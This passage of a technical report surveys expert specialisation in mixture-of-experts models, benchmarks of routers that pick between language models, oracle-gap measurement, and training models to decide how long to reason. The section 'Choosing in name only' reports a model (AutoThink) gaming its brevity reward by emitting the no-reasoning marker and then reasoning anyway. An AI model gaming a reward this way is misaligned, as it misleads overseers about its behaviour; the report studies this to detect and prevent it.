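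Across all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 between domains. Formal reasoning raises the first figure considerably because it supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within domains. If each domain counts equally, the average is about 19 points. Formal reasoning also includes nearly identical tasks, such as addition in digits and addition in words, which are likely to share neurons. The effect was weakest in social reasoning, but losses were larger within domains than between them in every domain and in all six models.

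Shared vocabulary could explain some of this, because physical problems mention objects and social ones mention feelings. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an old and weak model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed only the broad division between language and everything else. The three kinds of reasoning separated only in models that could solve the tasks.

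### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies intervened at very different scales. An expert in Command A+ is a large sub-network, and removing a family removed an eighth of the 128 experts. Han and colleagues disturbed one neuron in a thousand. Neurons for arithmetic could form a distinct group but be scattered across dozens of experts that also contain neurons for other purposes. Removing whole experts would then damage several abilities at once, even though each ability depends on separate neurons.

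Salomone and colleagues chose the experts that the routers used most for a subject, while Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Since heavy use is a poor guide to importance in Command A+, a family chosen by use probably includes some experts that matter little and misses some that matter more. Command A+ could also send tokens to replacement experts after the removal, whereas an ordinary model has no router to find a substitute for a disturbed neuron.

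The studies differ most in their criteria. Salomone and colleagues judged a family by the greatest harm it did elsewhere, Han and colleagues by the average harm. Judged by averages, all four of the MIT domains would pass the one-third rule, with physical reasoning the closest to failing, at 4.1 against 16.0. The two teams also drew the boundaries in different places. Damage that spread from code to mathematics counted against the code family in Command A+, but would count as evidence for a module in the MIT study, where both belong to formal reasoning.

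The results are therefore compatible. Broad domains such as grammar and social reasoning may depend on largely separate neurons, while narrower skills within a domain share neurons and the boundaries between experts match neither the domains nor the skills. The MIT study tested only English, so it has no counterpart to the Arabic family. Salomone and colleagues suggest that a language with its own script and vocabulary is easier to separate than a skill, because a router can recognise it from the tokens alone. However, their conclusion applies to one model, and the MIT study included no mixture-of-experts models. Disturbing individual neurons in Command A+ would show whether the results differ because of scale or because of the models.

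### Specialisation built in by training

If specialisation doesn't reliably match the boundaries between experts, developers can train a model so that it does. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did this with small open models in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They made four copies of every layer and intended one copy each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, a division modelled on four networks in the human brain. A router in each layer sends each token to one copy.

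Training had three stages. In the first, the researchers used 3,055 worked examples in which another model, GPT-4o, had labelled every sentence with one of the four subjects. Each copy learned from the sentences with its label. In the second, they kept the copies fixed and trained the routers on the same examples. In the third, they trained everything together on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The copies stayed specialised through this last stage, although nothing in it forced them to.

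Removing the logic expert caused a large loss on mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. The experts' roles overlapped somewhat, since removing the world expert also lowered performance on social problems in one broad collection of tasks. Removing the language expert ruined performance on every test, usually reducing it to the level of guessing. The early layers send nearly all tokens to the language expert, whatever the subject, so the later layers can't work without it.

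That last result is the opposite of the MIT finding that disturbing language neurons barely affects reasoning, and of the evidence from patients who still understood events after losing much of their language network. The size of the removal probably explains the difference from the MIT study. Han and colleagues disturbed a few neurons that matter for grammar and left the rest of the early processing intact, while AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the path by which almost every token enters the network.

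Specialisation did not clearly improve accuracy. On six tests, the specialised version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, averaged 36.3%, compared with 35.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same data and 33.6% for a version whose first-stage labels were random. The ranking is different over a longer list of eight tests, whose averages are shown in the table.

| Base model | Ordinary model | Four copies, not specialised | Four specialised copies |
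|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.4 | 51.1 | 52.2 |

At both model sizes, the ordinary model beat the specialised one on seven of the eight tests, mostly by small margins. Specialised copies did better than unspecialised ones, so meaningful labels help if a developer has already decided to divide the network. But these results are no reason to divide it for the sake of accuracy.

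When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed whichever expert seemed least relevant to each test, the specialised Llama model's average score on the six tests rose from 36.3% to 37.4%. The routers must have been sending some tokens to an expert that made the answers worse. Removing a solver from SATzilla's pool could improve its results for the same reason.

The training recipe worked when the researchers copied entire layers. When they copied only the part that a standard mixture of experts copies, specialisation appeared in the one-billion-parameter model but not in the three-billion-parameter model, so the recipe may not work in a model the size of Command A+.

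### Pathways between unequal experts

Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, examined whether experts in successive layers form *pathways*, groups that handle a task together without needing the rest of the network. They used tiny networks with three layers, each containing a network of 32 neurons, another of 16 and a connection that passed the input on unchanged. The networks learned 82 simple tasks from neuroscience that required tracking signals and responding at the right moment.

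With ordinary training, no such pathways formed. The researchers trained 20 networks in the same way and compared how much each relied on its larger experts for each task. The average correlation between networks was 0.03, so they had divided the work in unrelated ways. The networks also needed experts with small weights. They got 98.2% of responses right, but accuracy fell to 16.4% when the researchers blocked every expert that supplied less than a fortieth of a layer's output (a weight below 0.025).

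Cook and colleagues then changed the training in two ways. They penalised the network for using an expert in proportion to the square of the expert's size, so the penalty for the 32-neuron expert was four times that for the 16-neuron one, and the direct connection had no penalty. They also reduced the penalty on tasks that the network still did badly, to keep training from lowering the penalty by leaving those tasks unlearned. With both changes, the correlation between networks rose to 0.71.

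The second change was to switch off weakly used experts at random during training. An expert with weight w dropped out with probability

$$p = 0.8 \times \left(1 - \frac{w}{0.1}\right) \quad \text{if } w < 0.1,$$

and never if its weight was 0.1 or more. At a weight of 0.05, for example, the probability is 40%. The network could no longer count on small contributions, so it learned to manage without them. Blocking weak experts now lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, instead of 82. The price was a drop in normal accuracy from 98% to about 86%, which Cook and colleagues call relatively minor. For an operator it would be a large loss, worth accepting only if experts often failed.

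### Where the damage goes

Damage stayed mostly local when researchers removed the Arabic experts, disturbed the neurons of one MIT domain, or switched off a logic expert that training had set apart. The damage spread when other parts depended on the missing one, as with the language expert and the weakly used experts in Cook's networks. Redundancy partly made up for the loss of the busiest experts in Command A+. Luthra's claim that a failure in one module leaves the whole stable is therefore true of only some networks and modules, and a developer has to test each case because neither a module's name nor the amount of work it does predicts the result.

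Specialisation can confine an expert's failure to one skill, but it also makes the other experts less able to compensate. Suppose that 2% of a service's requests are in Arabic and that a failure of the Arabic experts lowers accuracy on those from 80% to 20%, leaving the rest at 80%. Average accuracy falls by 1.2 points. A redundant system might lose the same 1.2 points on every kind of request, leaving all users with 78.8% accuracy. However, the specialised system's failure is easier to trace to its source and to repair without disturbing the other experts.

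In most of these experiments, as in the brain studies, the damaged part stops contributing, and here the router accounts for its absence. In the four-expert example, removing A changed the output from 3.2 to −0.1. The router does not check whether an expert's answer is sensible, so if A had stayed in place and returned −4 instead of 4, it would still have received a weight of 0.73, and the output would have been −2.7. The MIT study comes closest to this case because the disturbed neurons carried plausible but wrong information, and the damage stayed mostly within one domain. However, the study involved very few neurons and short answers, and an early error has more chances to affect later steps in a long answer.

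None of the experiments damaged the router itself, so they don't compare the effects of damaging a method with those of damaging the selector, as the monkey experiment did. They also don't cover hostile inputs that manipulate routing.

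## Benchmark comparisons of routers that choose between models

A router that chooses between whole models is easier to judge than the router in a mixture of experts, whose mistakes are hard to count because it picks parts that can't answer a question by themselves. Researchers run every model in the pool on the same questions and mark the answers. They can then work out the scores of any router, the best single model, and an oracle that always picks the best model for each question.

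### How a router picks a model

Most routers work in four steps. An *encoder*, usually a small language model, turns the query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for queries with similar meanings. The router then estimates each model's chance of answering correctly, subtracts a penalty for the model's price, and sends the query to the model with the highest result. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the result for model m as

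$$U_m = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{p}_m - \lambda\,c_m$$

Here p̂ₘ is the estimated chance, cₘ is the price on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the price matters. With λ at 0 the router chooses by accuracy alone, and with λ at 1 it always picks the cheapest model.

The hard part is the estimate. A *nearest-neighbour* router finds the past queries whose embeddings are closest to the new one and counts how often each model got them right. In the example below, the new query's embedding is (4, 3), and the pool has a large model with a price of 1 and a small model with a price of 0.1. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.)

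| Past query | Embedding | Distance from (4, 3) | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | 1.0 | right | right |
| 2 | (5, 3) | 1.0 | right | right |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 1.4 | right | wrong |
| 4 | (4, 1) | 2.0 | wrong | right |
| 5 | (6, 4) | 2.2 | right | wrong |
| 6 | (0, 8) | 6.4 | wrong | right |

A router that uses five neighbours leaves out query 6. The large model got four of the other five right and the small model got three, so their estimated accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6. If only accuracy matters, the large model gets the new query. With λ at 0.2, the large model scores 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 and the small model scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46, so the query goes to the small model. The small model scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.18.

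This method can choose the wrong model. Only the small model solved query 4, but the large model did better overall on neighbouring queries, so a router choosing on accuracy alone would send an identical query to the large model.

Other routers replace the lookup with a trained network, or with a language model that reasons about the query. The extra complexity doesn't guarantee better choices. In *LLMRouter*'s tests, the reasoning router Router-R1 averaged 22.3, compared with 37.9 for a rule that always picked the smallest model. Router-R1's selector was a small model, with 3 billion parameters.

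### Cascades

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, describe FrugalGPT, a cascade that runs the cheapest model first. A separate model scores the answer, and if the score is below a threshold, the query goes to the next-cheapest model.

With the prices above, a query costs 0.1 if the small model's answer is accepted and 1.1 if it goes on to the large model. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of queries and the large model on 80%, and the scorer accepts all of the small model's correct answers and a quarter of its wrong ones. The remaining 30% of queries go on to the large model. If it solves 60% of them, the cascade is right on 60 + 18 = 78% of all queries, at an average cost of 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. That is 2 points less accurate than using the large model for everything, and 60% cheaper. A worse scorer would weaken this result by accepting more wrong answers or by passing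 on queries that the small model had already solved.

### The LLMRouterBench comparison

Li and colleagues compared ten routers, using answers from 33 models to questions from 21 datasets. One pool of 20 small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions from 15 of the datasets, and another pool of 13 large models, including GPT-5, answered questions from ten mostly harder ones. The routers that needed training were trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%. The table shows results for the small models, with every dataset weighted equally.

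| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC, the worst router | 61.3 |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.0 |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

The best router scored 3.9 points higher than the best single model, closing 17% of the gap between that model and an oracle that always picks the best model for each task. The winners of the logic-solver competitions closed more than 60% of the equivalent gap.

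A router that knew only which dataset a question came from, and which model did best on that dataset, would have scored higher than any router tested. Li and colleagues infer that routers mostly learn to tell broad subjects apart, such as mathematics and programming. The Avengers router does little more than that. It sorts past queries into 64 groups by their embeddings and records which models did well in each group, without training a neural network. Replacing its encoder with an outdated one lowered its score by only 1.5 points.

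More than half of the gain came from two programming tests. Qwen3-8B solved about 55% and 62% of the problems in these tests, and Avengers solved 76% and 75% by sending the problems to models that were better at code. Accuracy fell from 39.6% to 37.8% on emotion recognition, the kind of task that Qwen3-8B handled worst.

Much of the remaining gap to the oracle comes from questions that few models can answer. On the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, Avengers was right 24.6% of the time and another leading router 23.2%. Choosing a model at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the routers had learned only a little about these questions.

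In the pool of large models, the best single model, GPT-5, scored 66.0%, and the best router, Avengers-Pro, scored 68.6%. About 1.9 points of this 2.6-point gain came from one test of software repair. GPT-5 solved 16.7% of the problems in that test, nine of the other twelve models solved more, and the router solved 35.2%. This time the router did improve on the weakest results, since its lowest score on any test was 26.4%, compared with GPT-5's 16.7% on software repair. The overall gain would be much smaller in a pool whose strongest model had no such weakness.

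### Commercial routers

Li and colleagues also tested the automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many suppliers' models. On the nine tests with results for the router, it averaged 49.7%, about a quarter below GPT-5's 65.6%, although GPT-5 was among the models it could choose from. The router has no result for the tenth test, on using tools, but leaving that test out barely changes GPT-5's average. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model the router could not choose, averaged 57.6% on the same nine tests at about 4% of the cost of the router's choices. These results apply to the service and the models available to its router at the end of 2025.

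Newer routers can choose from better models, but they don't necessarily pick the highest-rated ones. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) lists how often routers chose each model and its score on a general quality index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 and received 1,746 queries, Kimi K3 scored 60 and received 735, and Claude Fable 5 scored 62 and received one. The index ignores price, and a model with a lower average can still be the best at a particular task, so these counts alone don't prove that the choices were wrong.

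### The routing plateau

Papers that introduce a new router usually report that it beats earlier ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that these gains came partly from differences in the tests, so they ran 21 routers under the same conditions on five benchmarks. The top five, with the nearest-neighbour router in second place, averaged between 76.8% and 77.0%, a spread of 0.22 points. Statistical tests found no significant difference between any of the pairs that could be compared.

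The best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark, and the best single model scored 11.4 to 37.2 points below it. The best router therefore beat the best single model by at most 0.8 points on at least one benchmark, and by at least 7.8 points on another, so the benefit of routing depends heavily on the pool of models and the questions.

Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to routers learning which models are good overall, but not which model will solve a particular query. To test this, they separated out the hard queries, which no more than about three in ten of the models could solve. Correct answers to these queries were spread fairly evenly across the pool, but the routers chose the models with the best overall records almost as often as on other queries. Hard queries made up at most 16% of the total in four of the five benchmarks, but accounted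 for more than half of the oracle gap in all five.

Some pairs of routers chose different models for up to 70% of queries, but the two routers in a pair were right about equally often. In a typical 1,000 disagreements on a benchmark with nine models, only the first router would be right on 78 queries and only the second on 67. On the other 855, the choice would make no difference because both models were right or both were wrong.

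Lu and colleagues improved routers only slightly by increasing the training set from 23,027 queries to 302,371, using a larger encoder, and letting the encoder adapt to the task. Together these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers from 68.1% to 69.4%, a gain of 1.24 points that still left them 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the same data and the larger encoder also reached 69.4%, without adapting the encoder.

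The plateau may reflect a lack of information in the query more than a fault in the routers, as in the theoretical example with two methods. Lu and colleagues suggest showing routers part of each model's answer, but the results of systems that see complete answers are not encouraging. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) ran eight small models on every question and had a checker choose among the answers. This system beat the best single model on a science test (89.3% to 87.3%), matched it on another test and did worse on two others.

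A checker can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a language model chose among five answers that a single model had given to each graduate-level science question. It chose a right answer in 5 of the 18 cases where the first answer was wrong and another was right, but it chose a wrong answer in 15 of the 283 cases where the first was right. Always keeping the first answer would have been more accurate. The five answers were identical in 88% of cases, so there was little to gain from choosing. Different models give more varied answers, which leaves more room for gains, but a checker still helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

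### Routers that stop choosing

Routing collapse also happens between whole models. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Ye in which trained routers tended to settle on a few preferred models. In Lu and colleagues' own comparison, the HybridLLM router's score on each benchmark was exactly the same with all six encoders (71.67% on one benchmark, for example). A router that ignored the query would produce this pattern.

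Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, traced a routing collapse to an imbalance in the training labels. They ran four versions of Google's Gemma 4 on 51,689 queries and recorded the smallest version that gave a fully correct answer to each. They then trained three routers on 12,000 everyday instructions to predict this version. The smallest of the four was the right label for 79.3% of the instructions, so a router could reach 79.3% accuracy by always choosing it.

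On 3,000 new instructions, all three routers almost never picked a larger version, and they scored 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40%. Garg and Sagtani then replaced the information about the queries with random numbers, and in a separate test they shuffled the labels. The score was 79.30% both times, which means the routers had learned only how common each label was.

The original training counted every wrong label equally. When Garg and Sagtani gave more weight to the rarer labels, accuracy fell to 41.6%, but the router recognised 55% of the queries that needed the largest version. It recognised only 13% and 9% of those that needed the two middle versions. The queries therefore contained some useful information that the router had not learned to use in ordinary training.

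The accuracy of the collapsed routers does not show which users are harmed. Garg and Sagtani count 621 queries that went to too weak a model and one that went to a needlessly strong one, so almost every user who needed a better model did not get one. The harm can be much greater on unfamiliar kinds of query. A collapse onto the strongest model would instead waste money without lowering accuracy below that of the best single model. Operators can detect either kind of collapse by counting how often the router picks each model and by repeating the test with shuffled labels.

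### How much of the oracle gap is real

A large oracle gap can come from a varied pool, a poor router or errors in measurement. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) separates the first two. It counts a model as able to solve a query only if its success rate there reaches a set threshold, and proves that

$$\text{oracle gap} = D \times e$$

where D is the share of queries that some models in the pool can solve and others can't, and e is the router's error rate on those queries. If the models differ on 30% of queries and the router picks wrongly on half of them, the gap is 15 points. Errors in measurement can increase D by making models seem to differ when they don't.

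Luck is one source of error, because it raises the oracle's score for language models as it does for logic solvers. Suppose each of ten models has an independent 10% chance of solving a question. A router has to commit to one model before seeing its answer, so it can't do better than 10%. The oracle scores 65%, because at least one of the ten models will be right that often (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) measured this effect using 30 answers from each of 11 models to every question. It compared the oracle with an ideal router that knows every model's success rate on every question but must choose one model before seeing any answers. If the models' answers vary independently, the oracle's advantage is 0.4 points on school arithmetic, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science. No router that picks one model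 in advance can gain these points, but a cascade might, because it can look at one answer and then ask for another.

Lu and colleagues also repeated their test with nine models and 5,000 questions, collecting ten answers to each question from each model and counting a model as right only if most of its answers were. The oracle's score fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and its lead over the best router fell from 14.3 to 13.3 points, so 93% of the lead remained. The 93% figure is approximate because they didn't rescore the router's choices by the new standard.

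Marking errors can also favour the oracle. Suppose 20 models all get a question wrong, and the marker accepts 2% of wrong answers. A router that picks one model has a 2% chance of undeserved credit, but the oracle has a 33% chance if the marking errors are independent.

Garg and Sagtani used another language model as their main marker and checked its marking against the answer keys of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the medical test MedQA. A length limit had cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. The table shows how many points higher the largest version of Gemma 4 scored than the smallest.

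| Test | Marked by a language model | Marked by the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.9 | 28.9 |
| MedQA | 50.7 | 40.4 |

On MMLU, the marker often denied full marks to answers with the right letter, particularly those from the largest version. On MedQA, it gave the two largest versions credit for well-written answers with the wrong letter. Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of what routing could gain are substantially inflated, but their MMLU result suggests the opposite. They also measured the difference between a small model and a large one rather than the oracle gap. If the large model solves everything the small one does, using it for every query captures the whole gain without a router. Their study shows that marking can shift such estimates by 10 points or more in either direction, but not that most of the oracle gap is an error.

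The third problem is picking winners after the test. If researchers try many routers on the same questions, the luckiest will look like an improvement even if all are equally good. Picking the best single model this way instead inflates the baseline, which makes the oracle's lead look smaller on average. Shihab and colleagues calculated ranges that allow for both kinds of selection. Their results for eight small models are below, in percentage points except for the last column.

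| Test | Oracle's lead over best single model | 95% range after correction | Best router's gain | Share of lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| Common sense | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| Arithmetic | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| General knowledge | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The oracle's lead remains after the correction on all four tests, but the routers' gains are much less certain. Shihab and colleagues calculated a joint range for the best of eleven policies, eight of which each used a single fixed model. The range started at zero on every test, so the data don't establish that any router in the group beat the best single model. They don't rule out a useful gain either, because each test had only 200 or 300 questions and the upper ends of the ranges were between 12 and 21 points. The paper's abstract states that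 strong routers beat the best fixed model, but these ranges don't establish that.

Together, the corrections shrink the oracle gap by a few points, but most of it remains. The models in these pools solve different questions, though nobody has shown that a router could predict from the query alone which of them will succeed.

### Saving money and raising accuracy

Supporters of routing claim that it can match the best single model for less money and that it can give more accurate answers. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Saving money is also easier, because a router only has to recognise queries that a cheaper model can solve too. Such queries are common. In the benchmark with nine models, 64% of the queries were solved by at least half of the models. To raise accuracy, a router has to find the few models that succeed where the strongest one fails.

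*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) tested a lookup table that assigns one model to each type of task. On 294 tasks, it solved 17 more than Claude Opus 5, the best single model, and cost 57% less. Because 5.4% of individual results changed when the test was repeated, the gain of 5.8 percentage points is only just distinguishable from noise, but the cost saving is far too large to be noise. In LLMRouterBench, however, choosing the best model for each dataset closed only 22% of the gap between the best single small model and the oracle, so task type doesn't account for most of the gap in every pool of models.

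The table compares several selectors with the best single model in the same test. For the results from Shihab and colleagues, the baseline is the best model for each dataset.

| Selector | Source | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers-Pro, set for accuracy | Li and colleagues | +2.6 | −2% |
| Avengers-Pro, set for economy | Li and colleagues | +0.3 | −30% |
| RouteLLM | Li and colleagues | +1.7 | −11% |
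| FrugalGPT | Li and colleagues | −6.3 | −53% |
| Avengers-Pro | Shihab and colleagues | +1.1 | −32% |
| FrugalGPT | Shihab and colleagues | +0.1 | −38% |
| Lookup by task type | *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* | +5.8 | −57% |

Savings of roughly a third recur across different pools of models, but they are not guaranteed. The paper that introduced FrugalGPT reported savings of up to 98% at equal quality. In the test by Li and colleagues, FrugalGPT halved the cost but lost 6.3 points. Their largest saving at equal accuracy, 31.7% with Avengers-Pro, slightly overstates what an operator can expect, because they picked the setting from 101 possibilities after seeing the results, and an operator has to choose in advance. A somewhat more cautious setting saved 24% and scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.

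Average accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy changes for particular users. With the economy setting in the table, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 33.1% on software repair and fell from 69.5% to 65.0% on tasks that involve tools.

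## Experiments on choosing a way of reasoning or a tool

A single model can also choose its own procedure. It may answer at once or reason first, and it may work in prose or write a program. The baseline is then the same model using its best single procedure for every task.

When the choice is how long to reason, the baseline of always reasoning at length is hard to beat on accuracy. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy tasks with or without long reasoning, but only 20% of hard tasks with short answers and 60% with long reasoning. If a fifth of all tasks are hard, the model solves 88% by always reasoning at length and 80% by always answering briefly. A selector that recognises a share s of the hard tasks, and uses long reasoning only on those, solves (80 + 8s)%. Even a perfect selector therefore only matches the baseline. It saves computation, but it can't raise accuracy unless long reasoning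 makes some answers worse.

*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) defines the aim as choosing, for each query, the mode whose answer has the highest expected value, which is close to Rice's definition. It also proposes a separate score for how well a model chooses its mode. Final accuracy can't isolate that skill because it also depends on how well the model performs in each mode.

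### Training a model to choose how long to reason

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, to choose between long and short answers. In the first stage, the model imitated two answers to each problem, a long one from the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from a small mathematics model. Each answer began with a marker for its style. The model could then write in either style, depending on the marker, but had not learned which style suited which problem.

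The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, in four repeated steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a problem, and the marker it produces first makes each answer short or long.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer of either length earns −1. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the preference for short answers.
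3. The program subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each reward.
4. Training makes the markers and words of above-average answers more likely, and those of below-average answers less likely.

For example, suppose γ is 0.2 and the model writes four long answers, all correct, and four short ones, two of them correct. The average reward is 0.4. Each long answer is 0.4 above the average, each correct short answer is 0.6 above it, and each wrong one is 1.4 below it. These differences add up to +1.6 for the long answers and −1.6 for the short ones, so the model becomes more likely to reason at length on such problems.

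The reward also determines how much accuracy the model should give up for brevity. If long answers are correct with probability p_L and short ones with probability p_S, their expected rewards are (2 − γ)p_L − 1 and 2p_S − 1. Short answers therefore earn more whenever

$$p_S > \left(1-\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)p_L$$

If γ is 0.2 and long answers are correct 90% of the time, the training rewards the model for switching to short answers once those are correct more than 81% of the time. The model can therefore lose up to 9 percentage points of accuracy on such problems.

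### How training collapses into one mode

The standard version of this algorithm averages the update over all the tokens in an answer. The marker is one token in 501 when the answer has 500 tokens but one in 5,001 when it has 5,000, so the same reward moves the choice only a tenth as much in the longer answer. When Fang and colleagues used this version, fewer than ten of the 1,024 answers in each update were long within 120 updates, which they attribute to this imbalance. The model had stopped distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, which is routing collapse inside a single model.

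Their remedy gives the marker a fixed weight of 1/1,000, whatever the length of the answer, and averages the remaining tokens separately. With this change, the model at first reasoned at length more often because long answers were more accurate. As its short answers improved, it returned to using them for easier problems. With a weight of 0.5, the model settled its choices so early that it assigned problems to long reasoning before its short answers could improve.

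*Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) guards against the same collapse in a different way. Its model was strongly biased toward short reasoning at first, so training phased in the rewards for short answers.

### Savings and losses against always reasoning at length

The table compares the finished Thinkless model with the original small model, which reasons at length on every problem. AIME is a competition for strong school students, and GSM8K consists of simple word problems.

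| Test | Always long: accuracy (%) | Always long: tokens | Thinkless: accuracy (%) | Thinkless: tokens | Long answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0 | 18,063 | 27.3 | 7,099 | 100 |
| MATH-500 | 86.1 | 5,675 | 81.8 | 2,555 | 52 |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8 | 3,029 | 94.6 | 1,144 | 26 |
| GSM8K | 83.5 | 1,919 | 84.2 | 624 | 13 |

Averaged over the four tests, Thinkless used 60% fewer tokens and lost 1.3 points of accuracy. The choice of mode can't explain all of that saving, because on AIME the model reasoned at length on every problem and still used 61% fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning had also made its long answers shorter, which an operator could want even in a model that doesn't choose between modes.

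The loss on MATH-500 also has more than one cause. After the imitation stage, before the model had learned to choose, Fang and colleagues tested versions trained on three different collections of answers. When made to reason at length on every problem, these versions scored between 82.8% and 83.6%, so most of the 4.3-point loss probably occurred before the model began choosing. The main comparison uses the original model, which had neither stage of training, as its baseline. The cleanest baseline would be the finished model with the long marker forced on every problem.

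On GSM8K, a short-answer mathematics model of the same size beat both systems in the table, scoring 85.7% with 447 tokens per problem. But it scored only 11.3% on AIME. The best single procedure on one test can do poorly on another, though here the procedures belong to different models.

### Choosing in name only

A model can also learn to earn the reward for brevity while still writing long answers. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined AutoThink, an earlier system that counts an answer as unreasoned if it opens with the marker that normally ends the reasoning. AutoThink's model learned to produce that marker first and then reason anyway. After the first stage of training, its answers to AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens when counted as unreasoned and 11,976 when counted as reasoned. Counting markers would therefore have suggested that the model was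 choosing between two distinct modes, although their answers were nearly the same length.

To solve this, Gan and colleagues set a separate length limit for each problem, because a genuinely direct answer to a complex problem can be longer than a reasoned answer to a simple one. A reasoned answer ends with a written solution that leaves out the exploration, so the length of that solution indicates how long a direct answer should be. They set each problem's limit at twice the average length of its written solutions, so an average of 400 tokens gives a limit of 800.

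A direct answer within the limit earned 2 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, while one over the limit earned −2 whether right or wrong. A reasoned answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A direct answer within the limit therefore has the higher expected reward when 3p_S − 1 > p_L, where p_S and p_L are the probabilities that the direct and reasoned answers are right. If reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, a direct answer needs only a 63% chance of success. If reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, it needs 40%. The reward thus favours reasoning on hard problems, but on easy ones it can favour direct answers at a much larger loss of accuracy than the Thinkless reward allows at γ = 0.2.

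On five mathematics tests, the trained models used about half as many tokens as the models they started from, and were more accurate. Among the answers counted as direct, the share that contained disguised reasoning stayed below 10%. The gain in accuracy doesn't show that choosing when to reason helped, because reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems can improve a model's answers by itself. A fair baseline would be a model given the same training with reasoning always on.

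### Tasks where more reasoning helps little

All these tests are mathematical, and longer reasoning usually helps in mathematics. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests tasks that most people find easy, the benefit of longer reasoning depended strongly on the kind of task. The study gave 18 models 544 prompts, arranged in families of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

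The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they were consistently right across repeated attempts and all versions in a family for only 85.8% of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols. These figures overstate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once.

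*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) offers a likely explanation. Its 522 tasks ask what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit into a parking space. People solved 93.1% of the tasks, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 53.6%. The researchers sorted 8,573 failures by cause. In 53%, the model had misread something visible, such as an object's size or orientation. In another 41%, it had missed something the scene only implied. Faulty deduction caused just 5%. A model that misjudges the width of the parking space will usually reach the wrong conclusion, however carefully it reasons.

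### Tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy

Guo and colleagues also ran three models at different levels of reasoning effort. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's percentage accuracy on some of the eleven kinds of task. The last row is the unweighted average of all eleven, calculated from the published figures.

| Kind of task | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened earlier | 48 | 64 | 50 | 56 |
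| What caused an event | 58 | 64 | 61 | 61 |
| What is hidden from view | 50 | 52 | 57 | 60 |
| Whether an action is feasible | 41 | 44 | 49 | 56 |
| What another viewpoint would show | 30 | 40 | 46 | 44 |
| What is within reach | 22 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| Average of all eleven kinds | 40.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 49.2 |

Average accuracy rose with each increase in effort, but accuracy at working out what had happened earlier fell by 14 points between the second and third levels. Other models lost accuracy on different tasks. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash went from medium to high effort, its accuracy fell by 10 points at imagining another viewpoint and rose by 11 at judging what was within reach.

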